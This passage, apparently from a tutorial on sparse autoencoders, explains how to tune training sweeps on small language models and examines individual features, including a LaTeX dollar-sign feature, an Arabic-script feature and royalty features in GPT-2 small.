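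Researchers also decide which concepts are basic. In the example above, a merged feature for royalty and "queen" was a mistake only because the example had a separate direction for each. A language model might use "queen" as a unit, and an SAE that separated the two would then be less faithful to the model. Bricken and colleagues suspect that their model uses some of the combinations behind their features for "the" as units. Nabeshima lists as an open question whether an SAE trained on the toy data should learn the concepts that the researchers put in.

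Concepts may not be single directions either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work that found circular representations of some concepts in language models. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so no single feature can represent it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) built synthetic data from circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, and trained TopK SAEs on it. The features captured the space around each shape best at an intermediate sparsity level. Even when the SAE didn't capture a shape cleanly, further analysis could recover its structure. For such a concept, it may be more useful to ask which features jointly represent it than whether each feature is monosemantic.

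Finally, a dictionary can be too large or too small for a synthetic dataset because the dataset has a fixed number of concepts, but a language model may have no such number. "Royalty" can be divided into queens, reigning queens and queens in fairy tales, with no obvious place to stop, and Bricken and colleagues didn't reach a stopping point even with their largest dictionary.

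## Training sweeps on small language models: choosing the penalty, the dictionary size and the recipe

On a real language model, researchers have to choose λ and the dictionary size without knowing the correct features. They usually run a sweep, training many SAEs that differ in one or two settings and comparing them on quantities that are easy to measure, most commonly L0 and loss recovered. Neither depends on what any feature responds to, so a sweep can rule out bad settings but can't show that each feature in an SAE that does well on both tracks one concept.

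### The one-layer sweep

In the best-known sweep, Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer and tried several values of the penalty λ and several dictionary sizes.

Both a lower λ and a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction. Loss recovered rose from 79% with 4,096 features to 94.5% with 131,072. Bricken and colleagues describe these runs as part of a series with fixed λ, so the gain probably comes from dictionary size. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, like the earlier example of a feature for "king" in chess text, so it can improve reconstruction without more features firing at once.

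These percentages overstate the SAEs' performance because they are measured against setting a layer's activations to zero, which does unusual damage. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the experiment on GELU-1L and reached 92%. But replacing every activation vector with the average vector, which carries no information about the token, recovered 25%. Measured from that baseline, his SAE recovered 67 of the remaining 75 points, or 89%.

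The problem is worse in the residual stream, where zeroing erases everything the model has computed so far. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that an SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, but that with the reconstruction in place, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

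Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify the best SAE but didn't find one. They tried adding up the information needed to describe the SAE and the data, but this sometimes favored runs with an L0 in the hundreds, and it didn't track how interpretable the features seemed. They ended up relying on a combination of reconstruction error, the number of live features, how often those features fired, tests on toy data, and manual inspection of the features.

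### Feature splitting

Dictionary size also changes what the features respond to. As the dictionary grows, one feature can split into several, which is called feature splitting. The clearest case in the one-layer sweep is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 features in the dictionary, a single feature fired on all base64 text. With 4,096, three features together covered that text, and with 16,384 there were many more.

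Of the three features, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues noticed that its strongest examples decoded to readable text, while those of the other two did not. Distinguishing letters from digits helps predict the next token, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The digit feature therefore gave digits much lower scores as the next token than the letter feature did.

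The features for "the" split in a similar way, eventually into the hundred or so described earlier. The 512-feature dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-feature dictionary had one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier". The splits don't form a neat tree, because features at one dictionary size can both divide and merge to form those at the next.

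Whether splitting is an improvement depends on the concept someone wants to detect. The larger dictionaries describe base64 in more detail, but only the 512-feature dictionary has a single feature that detects all of it. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, the letter feature misses many digits, so labelling it "base64" would be inaccurate. Loss recovered still rises because the added detail improves it, and it doesn't measure whether a single feature detects the whole concept.

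Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would yield an ideal set of very specific features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary covers each cluster with fewer, broader features. If so, the exact size matters less, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a model. The synthetic experiments give reason for caution, because small dictionaries also mixed in correlated concepts and large ones left gaps in what the broad features covered.

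### Why small dictionaries contain single-token features

Bricken and colleagues base their view that single-token features are bundles of token-in-context features on the same reasoning about clusters. To see why a small dictionary would bundle them, suppose the token " P" occurs equally often in four kinds of text, and its activation is p + c₁, p + c₂, p + c₃ or p + c₄, depending on the kind. The shared part p has length 2, each cᵢ has length 1, and all five vectors are at right angles to one another, so every activation has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5.

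The best single feature for " P" points along the average of the four activations and reduces the squared error from 5 to 0.75. If the SAE uses a second feature for " P", the best split gives one kind of text its own feature and lets the other three share the other. This lowers the average error by 0.25, to 0.5. Using the second feature for a new token of the same kind would lower the error by 4.25, or 17 times as much.

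Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a second feature for " P" is worthwhile only if " P" is at least 17 times as common as the most common token without a feature. With a small dictionary, few tokens meet that condition, and most get one feature that ignores context. As the dictionary grows, the tokens without a feature become rarer, and the most common words start to get several features each. This fits the hundred features for "the".

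A single-token feature in a small dictionary is weak evidence about the language model, because the model may process the token in many different ways that the SAE has averaged together.

### The training recipe

Two SAEs with the same λ and dictionary size can still differ a lot because of how they were trained. Bricken and colleagues published detailed training advice, but warned that they had added their changes at different times and had not rigorously tested each one separately.

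They found that training on more data made features look sharper and easier to interpret. They ran the language model on 40 million passages, took activation vectors from 250 tokens in each, and shuffled these 10 billion vectors so that each batch drew on many passages. Training took a million steps with 8,192 vectors per step, and no vector appeared twice. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, gave a lower loss and more useful features, provided training ran for long enough.

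The most elaborate part of the recipe deals with dead features. A feature that never fires gets no gradient through its ReLU, so ordinary training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues restarted such features on inputs that the SAE was handling badly, a procedure they call resampling:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
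2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to its squared loss, so an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be picked.
4. For each dead feature, pick an input this way, scale it to length one, and make it the feature's new direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder weights the same way, with a length one fifth of the average for live features, and set its encoder offset to zero.
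6. Clear the optimizer's stored history for all the weights that changed.

The short encoder weights make a new feature fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the others less. This resampling method worked better than giving dead features random weights or leaving them alone. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training break down.

Bricken and colleagues checked the outcome by plotting a histogram of feature density, the share of tokens on which a feature fires. On a logarithmic scale, the histogram often had two humps. In one run, the right-hand hump was around one token in 100,000 and the left-hand one around one in 10 million. They could interpret almost all the features in the right-hand hump and almost none in the left. They named the left-hand hump the ultralow density cluster and took it to be an artifact of training. Counting only dead features would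 miss this cluster, because its features do fire occasionally. When both the dictionary and λ were large, the humps overlapped, and they then needed other statistics, such as each feature's encoder offset, to separate them.

### The same experiment on GELU-1L

Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card. He reproduced the main result. Six of the first eight features he examined outside the ultralow cluster seemed interpretable, including one for words in headlines and one for phrases such as "and I". His first few attempts had failed because λ was too high, which left almost every feature dead.

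Nanda's ultralow cluster was much larger than the one in the original work. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and removing all of them only lowered the loss recovered from 92% to 91%. Nearly all of these features had encoder weights pointing in the same direction, which he couldn't interpret. The same direction appeared in a second SAE trained with a different random seed.

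A commenter on the post suggested that such features are slowly dying. Their weights change only when they fire, so the rarer they get, the longer they take to disappear. Bricken and colleagues saw more of them die with longer training. But in Nanda's run, the rare features became more frequent after about 1.6 billion tokens, which would not be expected if they were dying. Nanda guessed that the cluster's size was due to his using the simpler kind of resampling, with random new weights.

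His cutoff of one in 10,000 also shouldn't be copied to other models. In the run by Bricken and colleagues described above, it would have removed much of the hump that contained the interpretable features. Putting the cutoff in the gap between the histogram's humps is safer.

Another researcher trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on the same model and ranked five parts of the recipe by their effect on L0 and loss recovered. Dictionary size came first and resampling second. Resampling with random weights did much worse than the procedure above, which supports Nanda's guess. The third was a learning rate warmup, which started at a tenth of the full rate and rose over 1,000 steps, at the start of training and after each resampling. The fourth was the learning rate itself.

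Shuffling ranked last and may not have helped at all. Three SAEs trained without it were among the best, although Bricken and colleagues advise shuffling. Most of these runs used only 245 million tokens, about 3% of what Bricken and colleagues used, and some stopped early, so they don't show whether shuffling helps in longer training. The researcher also expected many features in two of the sparsest SAEs to be single-token features. These SAEs had a good L0 for their loss recovered, but those metrics don't show whether an SAE contains any concept features.

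### Setting L0 directly

A researcher using a TopK SAE sets L0 directly by choosing k, whereas one using an L1 penalty chooses λ and finds out the L0 after training.

Gao and colleagues tested TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through the model. With 131,072 features, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less at a given L0 than standard, gated and other designs did. Explanations built from simple token patterns also accounted for more of the activations of TopK features than of standard ones, probably because TopK removes weak stray activations. But that test favors features tied to particular tokens, so it doesn't show that TopK finds more concepts.

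TopK doesn't prevent dead features. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. To reduce this, they started each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its direction, so that the feature initially responded to what it would add to the reconstruction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features to predict what the live ones fail to reconstruct. With both changes, only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

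They also found that the highest workable learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features, so a dictionary 16 times as large needs about a quarter of the learning rate. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6, so the same increase in size takes about five times as many tokens. A sweep that gives every dictionary the same settings will therefore undertrain the largest ones.

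*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the batch-wide version of TopK because some tokens carry more information than others. Suppose k is 2, one token has feature values of 9, 8 and 7, and another has 5, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 5 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, 9, 8, 7 and 5, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

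After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition between tokens in a batch, so a token's features don't depend on the other tokens. On GPT-2 small, with 3,072 to 24,576 features and a k of 16 to 64, BatchTopK mostly beat TopK at both reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people found the features easier to interpret.

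BatchTopK and JumpReLU are now the usual recommendations. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens software, marks standard L1, gated and TopK SAEs as legacy designs. It describes BatchTopK as easy to train and JumpReLU as possibly better but harder to get right. The default k is 100 for every model. That is about a fifth of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M's residual stream, and may be too high for a model that small. Gao and colleagues found that at a k of 512 on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, features became dense and their effects less interpretable, but they don't identify a safe ratio of k to dimensions. Recent experiments often use a lower k. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains on eight models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with a k of 64 and later 32, and an expansion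 factor of 16 throughout.

### Newer sweeps on small models

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Their TopK results, averaged over three seeds, were:

| k | Dead features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.3% | 68% |
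| 32 | 13.9% | 76% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 90% |

A modest dictionary on a small model therefore loses far fewer features than the 90% that Gao and colleagues saw, even without countermeasures. But live features can still be badly underused. At a k of 128, the most active tenth of the features accounted for 86% of all activation. Standard L1 SAEs were very sensitive to λ, and at an L0 of about 22, shrinkage weakened their activations by up to a quarter.

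Chaudhry and colleagues propose a design that penalizes regularly active features less and adds a small penalty on squared activations. At an L0 of about 32, it cut dead features to 1.3% but explained 72% of the variance instead of 76%. At an L0 of about 16, it had more dead features than TopK. They left open whether people would find its features easier to interpret.

The most direct recent test of dictionary size is *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* by Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026). They taught four models facts about invented authors, trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features on every layer, and turned down the features most specific to one author. They then divided the damage to the models' answers about that author by the damage to their answers about the others. A higher ratio means the features separated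 that author's facts more cleanly.

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the larger models but not GPT-2 small. At every dictionary size, nearly all the GPT-2 small features that fired on one author's text also fired on the others'. Hatua and colleagues suggest that extra features help only if the language model already represents the relevant information separately.

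This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one-layer sweep, where a much smaller model kept yielding new features at 256 per neuron, because the two used different measures. Features for a hundred kinds of "the" improve the reconstruction without helping to tell one invented author from another. Within each model family, the researchers changed only the dictionary size and let L0 vary with it, which could account for some of the differences. The score for GPT-2 large also jumped from 1.10 to 4.32 between 8,000 and 16,000 features, which may mean that something went wrong in the smaller SAEs.

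*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising L0 from 80 to 160 on Qwen3-1.7B barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. A sweep that tracked only variance explained would have missed this improvement.

### Why λ doesn't carry over between codebases

A λ copied from a paper often fails because programs that seem to use the same loss scale its parts differently. Suppose one program multiplies the activations by s and the squared error by c. Its loss, for the same dictionary, is

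$$c\,\lVert s(x-\hat{x})\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i s f_i = c s^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{cs}\sum_i f_i\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which dictionary is best. The program therefore behaves like one with the plain loss and a penalty of λ/(cs). If λ₀ works with the plain loss, the equivalent values are:

| Change from the plain loss | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|
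| Squared error averaged over n dimensions instead of summed | λ₀/n |
| Squared error multiplied by ½ | λ₀/2 |
| Activations multiplied by s | sλ₀ |
| Penalty averaged over m features instead of summed | mλ₀ |

The first row matters most. Bricken and colleagues print a formula with a summed error, but their text describes the error as an average over the vector's elements. If the text is right, their λ of 0.004 corresponds to about 2 (0.004 × 512) with a summed error, which accounts for most of the gap between their value and the 5 that Templeton and colleagues used. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which trains a sparse dictionary on a model's output weights, warns that the averaged error can't replace the summed one unless λ is rescaled.

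Published values of the penalty coefficient λ vary widely. Decode Research uses a λ of 5 in its example for a one-layer TinyStories model, with scaled activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used values from 0.012 to 0.06 to get L0s from about 50 to 820 on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Even within one codebase, the λ needed to reach a given L0 depends on the language model. To match L0s of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues needed λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B. When repeating an experiment, it is therefore better to match the L0 and treat the published λ as a first guess at most.

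### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines these results for a model about the size of Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions in its residual stream. The numbers are starting points, and nobody has shown that they are optimal.

The first step is to fix the layer, the text, the scaling of activations and the SAE design. BatchTopK with an auxiliary loss is the easiest design because it doesn't need λ. The settings that Bussmann and colleagues used on GPT-2 small are reasonable: batches of 4,096 tokens, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a billion tokens in total. Drawing each batch from many passages is sensible because the evidence against shuffling comes from short runs. Before the sweep, one run of about 120 million tokens, the length of the SAELens example, can catch mistakes in the code.

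The next step is to sweep the dictionary size and L0 together. Dictionaries of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features, each trained at L0s of 16, 32, 64 and 128, make 12 runs. Each fourfold increase in dictionary size needs half the learning rate and roughly twice as many tokens. With an L1 penalty, λ doubles from one run to the next, each run raises λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, and runs are compared by the L0 they reach.

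A useful plot for comparing runs shows loss recovered against L0, with one line for each dictionary size and the score for the average activation vector as a baseline. The density histogram and the share of dead features are also worth plotting for each run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed measuring the average similarity between feature directions, which can help rule out an L0 that is too low.

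A run is finished when loss recovered and the density histogram have both stopped changing. Even a small model can need a long run: Nanda's loss recovered was still improving at 2 billion tokens. Dictionary size has no comparable stopping point, because reconstruction tends to keep improving as the dictionary grows. The researcher instead chooses a size based on how finely they want to divide the concepts.

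| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all features die early | λ too high | Lower λ, or raise it more gradually |
| Features keep dying during training | Learning rate too high, batches too small or repetitive data | Lower the learning rate, mix more passages, add resampling or an auxiliary loss |
| A large hump of very rare features | Poor resampling or too little training | Restart features on badly reconstructed inputs, train longer |
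| Loss jumps after resampling | New features fire too strongly | Shorten their encoder weights, lower the learning rate briefly |
| High loss recovered, but hundreds of features per token | λ or k too low a constraint on activity | Raise λ, or lower k |
| High variance explained, but poor predictions | The SAE omits small details that the model uses | Raise L0 |
| Many features fire on every instance of one token | Dictionary too small to split them | Enlarge the dictionary |
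| A broad feature misses particular words | Absorption | Try a Matryoshka SAE or a smaller dictionary |

The sweep will usually leave several SAEs with similar scores, and the choice between them shouldn't be based on which scores highest. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible activation. It would beat every other SAE on the plot even though its features wouldn't explain anything.

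The remaining choice requires reading a random sample of features from each SAE, looking at weak activations as well as the strongest ones. If the aim is to find royalty, the test is whether any feature fires on "queen", "throne" and "monarch" but not on "Stephen King". An SAE that passes this test with 90% of the loss recovered is more useful for that purpose than one that fails it with 95%.

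## Close study of single features: a dollar sign, Arabic script and royalty

Researchers have run several tests on each of a few features to check whether it tracks one concept. A feature's strongest examples aren't enough to show this, because they leave out text where it fires weakly on something else and text where it should fire but doesn't.

### Five tests

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Specificity | When the feature fires, is the concept usually present? |
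| Sensitivity | When the concept is present, does the feature usually fire? |
| Consistency | Do weak activations fit the same description as strong ones? |
| Effect on the output | Does removing or boosting the feature change the model's predictions in a way that fits? |
| Comparison with neurons | Is the feature more than a copy of one neuron? |

Bricken and colleagues used all of these tests and also looked for a matching feature in a second model. They focused mainly on specificity because polysemantic units fail that test, whereas a monosemantic feature can still have low sensitivity. They included the consistency test because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest examples.

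"Specificity" here means what statisticians call precision. In statistics, specificity is the share of cases without the concept in which the detector does not fire. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in that statistical sense. The two measures can differ greatly when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present on 1,000 tokens in a million, and a feature fires on all of them and on 1% of the rest. Its statistical specificity is 99%, but only 1,000 of its 10,990 activations are on the concept, so its precision is about 9%.

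### A dollar sign in Pythia-70M

Logan Riggs Smith's *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023) contains an early case study. The SAE reconstructs the activations of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 2 of Pythia-70M (the third of six layers, numbered from zero). Smith chose feature 52 because a second, separately trained dictionary contained a nearly identical one. The title's count of 600+ is also based on such matches.

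In a sample of 500,000 tokens, the feature fired most strongly on dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting system that uses them to open and close formulas. It fired on the opening sign but not the closing one.

To find out what the feature depended on, Smith deleted the preceding tokens one at a time and ran the model again. In one passage, the activation on the last dollar sign was 5. Deleting an earlier ")$", the end of a previous formula, lowered it to 3.5, and deleting words such as "where", "let" and "for" also lowered it. No deletion raised it by more than 0.08. Because the activation on the dollar sign depends on earlier tokens, this is a token-in-context feature.

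Smith then sampled examples from every band of activation strength. Nearly all were LaTeX, but one was the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff", with an activation of 0.14. This could have meant that the feature responded to money as well as mathematics.

Sentences written to test the feature, however, suggested that it responds to dollar signs in mathematics rather than in prices. Adding the word "sold" cut the activation sharply, and adding mathematical words raised it. Smith then put each token in the vocabulary in front of the phrase " for all $". The tokens that raised the activation most were mainly ones that close a formula, although Smith couldn't explain all of them. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and those with the largest effect related to money.

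The weak activation on the tariff is also reasonable, unless the earlier text was about money. Pythia processes text from left to right, so at the dollar sign it has no access to "100 billion", and the sign could still begin a formula.

The proposed meaning fit poorly in one test, where Smith gave the model single tokens with no context. Of the tokens that activated the feature most, only the top one matched. Smith suggested that such inputs may be too unlike ordinary text to be a fair test.

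Subtracting the feature's contribution from the MLP activations changed the model's predictions only for LaTeX-related tokens, improving some and worsening others. The experiments did not show what the feature contributes to these predictions. The logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens it directly promotes, produced nothing meaningful for this feature or for the ten features with the best matches between dictionaries. Listing the tokens whose logits changed most after ablation also gave nonsense. Three more layers process the feature's contribution before the model makes a prediction, so its main effects may be indirect.

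The feature involves multiple neurons rather than copying one. On all ten of its strongest examples, about 60 neurons were above their own 80th percentile, though only three had an activation above 0.5. Smith estimated that 3 to 80 neurons were involved, or possibly several hundred, depending on the threshold. By contrast, in a dictionary that had mostly learned to copy neurons, Smith found a feature with one weight of 2.9 and no other above 0.04.

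Smith's case is strong on consistency and context, but it includes no measurement of specificity or sensitivity. Measuring them would require labelling a large sample of dollar signs as mathematics, money or something else.

### Arabic script in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues could measure both because they picked concepts that a computer can recognise from the characters alone. Their main example is a feature for Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. They gave each piece of text s the score

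$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when s is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That is more than 600 times the share expected if the feature fired at random. Specificity rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

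Most of the weakest activations were therefore on something other than Arabic script. This may be because the learned direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one, so that other concepts also activate the feature weakly, a possibility Bricken and colleagues raise for features in general. These weak activations have limited practical effect, because each unit of activation adds about the same amount to a token's logit and so multiplies its odds by about the same factor. If an activation of 1 triples the odds of an Arabic character relative to some other token, an activation of 5 multiplies them by 3⁵ = 243.

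The feature did less well on sensitivity. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", which works like the English "the", but a second feature fired on exactly those instances. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main feature fired only on the second token, and a third feature fired on the first. The SAE therefore represented the Arabic script that the main feature missed, but no single feature detected all of it.

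Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score was 0.74. For a rare concept, if the feature and the score could each only be on or off, the correlation would be roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}}$$

A specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 0.74² / 0.81 = 68%. This estimate is rough because the real correlation also depends on how strongly the feature fired.

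A low correlation may also be the fault of the score. Bricken and colleagues studied three more features in the same way:

| Feature | Correlation | A reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first halves of characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first halves of characters |
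| Base64 | 0.38 | The score also counts hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own |

In nearly all the DNA examples where the feature and the score disagreed, the feature was right. It even fired on the characters before "TCT" in "5'-TCT", which aren't DNA but show that DNA comes next. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting what followed. Anyone relying on the correlation alone would have counted this firing as an error.

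A feature's effect on the model's output is independent evidence for what the feature represents, because the SAE isn't trained on that effect. The Arabic feature most strongly promoted Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. Its contribution could still have been too small to matter, or other features might have cancelled it, so Bricken and colleagues tested this by setting the feature to zero throughout real passages. The model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting the full stop. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model generated text that matched the Arabic-script interpretation.

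Examining individual neurons would not have revealed the Arabic script feature. Its direction had weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. The most closely correlated neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic script as a small part. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found only one passage in Arabic script.

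This is about as thorough as a study of one feature can be, but it depends on a concept that is unusually easy to study. Bricken and colleagues say they picked features that were easy to analyse, and that a comparable score for something like text about fantasy games would be hard to define. Arabic script is also a property of how text is written rather than what it means. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) includes a rubric that separates concepts from "surface" rules, such as exact tokens, fixed phrases, markup and punctuation. A feature passes only if a shared meaning best explains at least six of ten strong activations and no surface rule is sufficient. The Arabic feature would probably fail, and the dollar sign feature might too.

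### Royalty in GPT-2 small

Royalty is defined by meaning, so it is a better test than a dollar sign or Arabic script of whether an SAE on a small model can find a concept feature. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the activations entering each of the model's 12 layers. Each SAE has 24,576 features and was trained with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of web text. On average, about 50 features are active at layer 6 and 65 at layer 8.

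Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each of these features, gives labels written by two language models, the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and the tokens that it promotes most according to the logit lens. Several features have labels that mention kings or royalty:

| Layer and feature | Automatic label, shortened | Activations per million tokens | Promoted tokens include |
|---|---|---|---|
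| 0: 18268 | The word "King" | 120 | King, king, Queen, Prince |
| 4: 14774 | Royalty, specifically kings | 150 | pin, dom, fish, STON |
| 4: 8666 | Names and titles related to royalty | 1,840 | throne, XIV, Majesty |
| 5: 20917 | The word "Royal" | 140 | ty, Palace, Rumble, Guard |
| 6: 3906 | Kings and royalty | 560 | esses, pin, doms, alties |
| 8: 15063 | Royalty and titles of monarchy | 1,690 | XVI, throne, Crown, Duchess |
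| 9: 1216 | "King" as a name or place | 400 | pin, doms, Kong, STON |

The narrower of the two layer 4 features on Neuronpedia is almost certainly a feature for the token "King", whatever its label. The tokens it promotes complete words such as "kingpin", "kingdom", "kingfish" and "KINGSTON", and only "kingdom" relates to monarchy. The layer 9 feature promotes much the same endings, along with "Kong", and in this case neither label on Neuronpedia mentions royalty. The layer 5 feature looks like the equivalent for "Royal", since Neuronpedia lists both "Palace" and "Rumble" as continuations, the latter as in the Royal Rumble wrestling event.

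Feature 3906 at layer 6 is harder to classify. It promotes the endings "pin" and "doms", which fit "king", but also "esses", which fits "princ", and "alties", which fits "roy". Two other promoted tokens are " prince" and " decree". The feature most likely fires on several royal words and word fragments, which would make it broader than a single-token feature. But the endings reflect spelling as much as meaning, since "kingpin" usually refers to a criminal and "royalties" to payments to an author.

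Feature 15063 at layer 8 is the better candidate for a concept feature. On Neuronpedia, its ten most promoted tokens include " dynasty", " Palace", " Queen" and the numerals XIV and XVI, which suggest kings called Louis. None of the ten is just an ending for "king". The feature fires 14 times as often as the layer 0 feature for "King". If the layer 0 feature's count on Neuronpedia roughly reflects how common that token is, feature 15063 must fire on many other words.

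Even so, this is direct evidence of what the feature promotes but only indirect evidence of when it fires. A feature that responded to European history in general might also promote "throne" and "Duchess". *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), which studied the layer 8 SAE, describes a feature that a statistical test picked out because it promoted common boys' names more than girls' names. On closer inspection, the feature appeared to fire mostly on punctuation after words such as "he" and "his". The paper also warns that the logit lens captures only a feature's direct effect, not its effects through later layers.

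The automatic labels are no more decisive. Neuronpedia labels one layer 0 feature "references to royalty", but at that point the model has only the token's identity and position, so the feature can't distinguish a king from Stephen King or Burger King. GPT-2 also uses the same weights to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the tokens a layer 0 feature promotes are roughly those whose representations lie closest to its direction. For this feature, " royal" ranks first by a wide margin, ahead of " roy" and " Royal", which makes it look like a feature for one word and its neighbours.

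Sometimes the two labels conflict. For one layer 4 feature on Neuronpedia, the first label is about royal titles and the second is about the fragment "Princ". For a layer 2 feature there, the first is about names such as "King" and "California", and the second is about royalty. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds that automatic explanations tend to be too broad.

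How often a feature fires can reveal a bad label. Bloom also trained a small dictionary of 1,536 features at layer 8, one of which is labeled as being about "geographical locations and titles related to royalty". Its promoted tokens on Neuronpedia, which include "doms", "esses" and " princes", roughly fit this label, but the feature fires on 2.66% of all tokens, or one in 38. If royal tokens were about as common as the activations of feature 15063, they could account for at most 6% of this feature's activations. It must fire mainly on other things, though it may respond most strongly to royalty.

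A dictionary of 24,576 features at the same layer has a much narrower feature that seems to be for "Queen". According to Neuronpedia, it fires on 130 tokens in a million and promotes " Anne", " Elizabeth" and " Victoria". No coordinate of the residual stream accounts for more than 0.6% of its direction's total weight, so the feature doesn't just copy one coordinate, though this check is less informative than it would be for an MLP feature.

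### A test for royalty

The labels, frequencies and promoted tokens don't show whether feature 3906 or 15063 fires on "Stephen King", or whether either one misses queens. Visitors can easily check both by running a feature on their own text, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains. Ma and colleagues found that negative examples similar to the real ones were better at exposing wrong explanations, which suggests that "Burger King" is a more useful test than a sentence about the weather.

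GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so the context has to come before the word under test. "The king moved to g1" is a poor chess probe because the chess comes too late. Spaces and capitals matter as well, since " king", " King" and "King" are different tokens. In the following probes, the test word is the last one:

| Probe | Royal? | How to read a failure |
|---|---|---|
| She was reading a novel by Stephen King | No | If the feature fires, it tracks the word or the surname |
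| We had lunch at Burger King | No | If it fires here too, it probably tracks the token in any context |
| White castled to protect the king | Decide beforehand | Firing is an error only if the chosen concept excludes chess pieces |
| After her coronation, the queen | Yes | If it is silent, check whether a feature for "queen" fires instead |
| Parliament limited the power of the monarch | Yes | If it is silent, the feature may cover a few common words or spellings |
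| The ambassador bowed to Her Majesty | Yes | If it is silent, forms of address may have a separate feature |

The combination of failures matters more than any single one. A feature that fires on all three kinds of "king" and on none of the last three probes is a token feature. One that fires on the chess king but not on the two names may respond to "king" as a common noun, and a sentence about a drug king would help test that. If the feature fires on everything except "queen", and a narrower feature fires on that word, absorption is a likely explanation. If no narrower feature fires on "queen", the original feature may be about kings.

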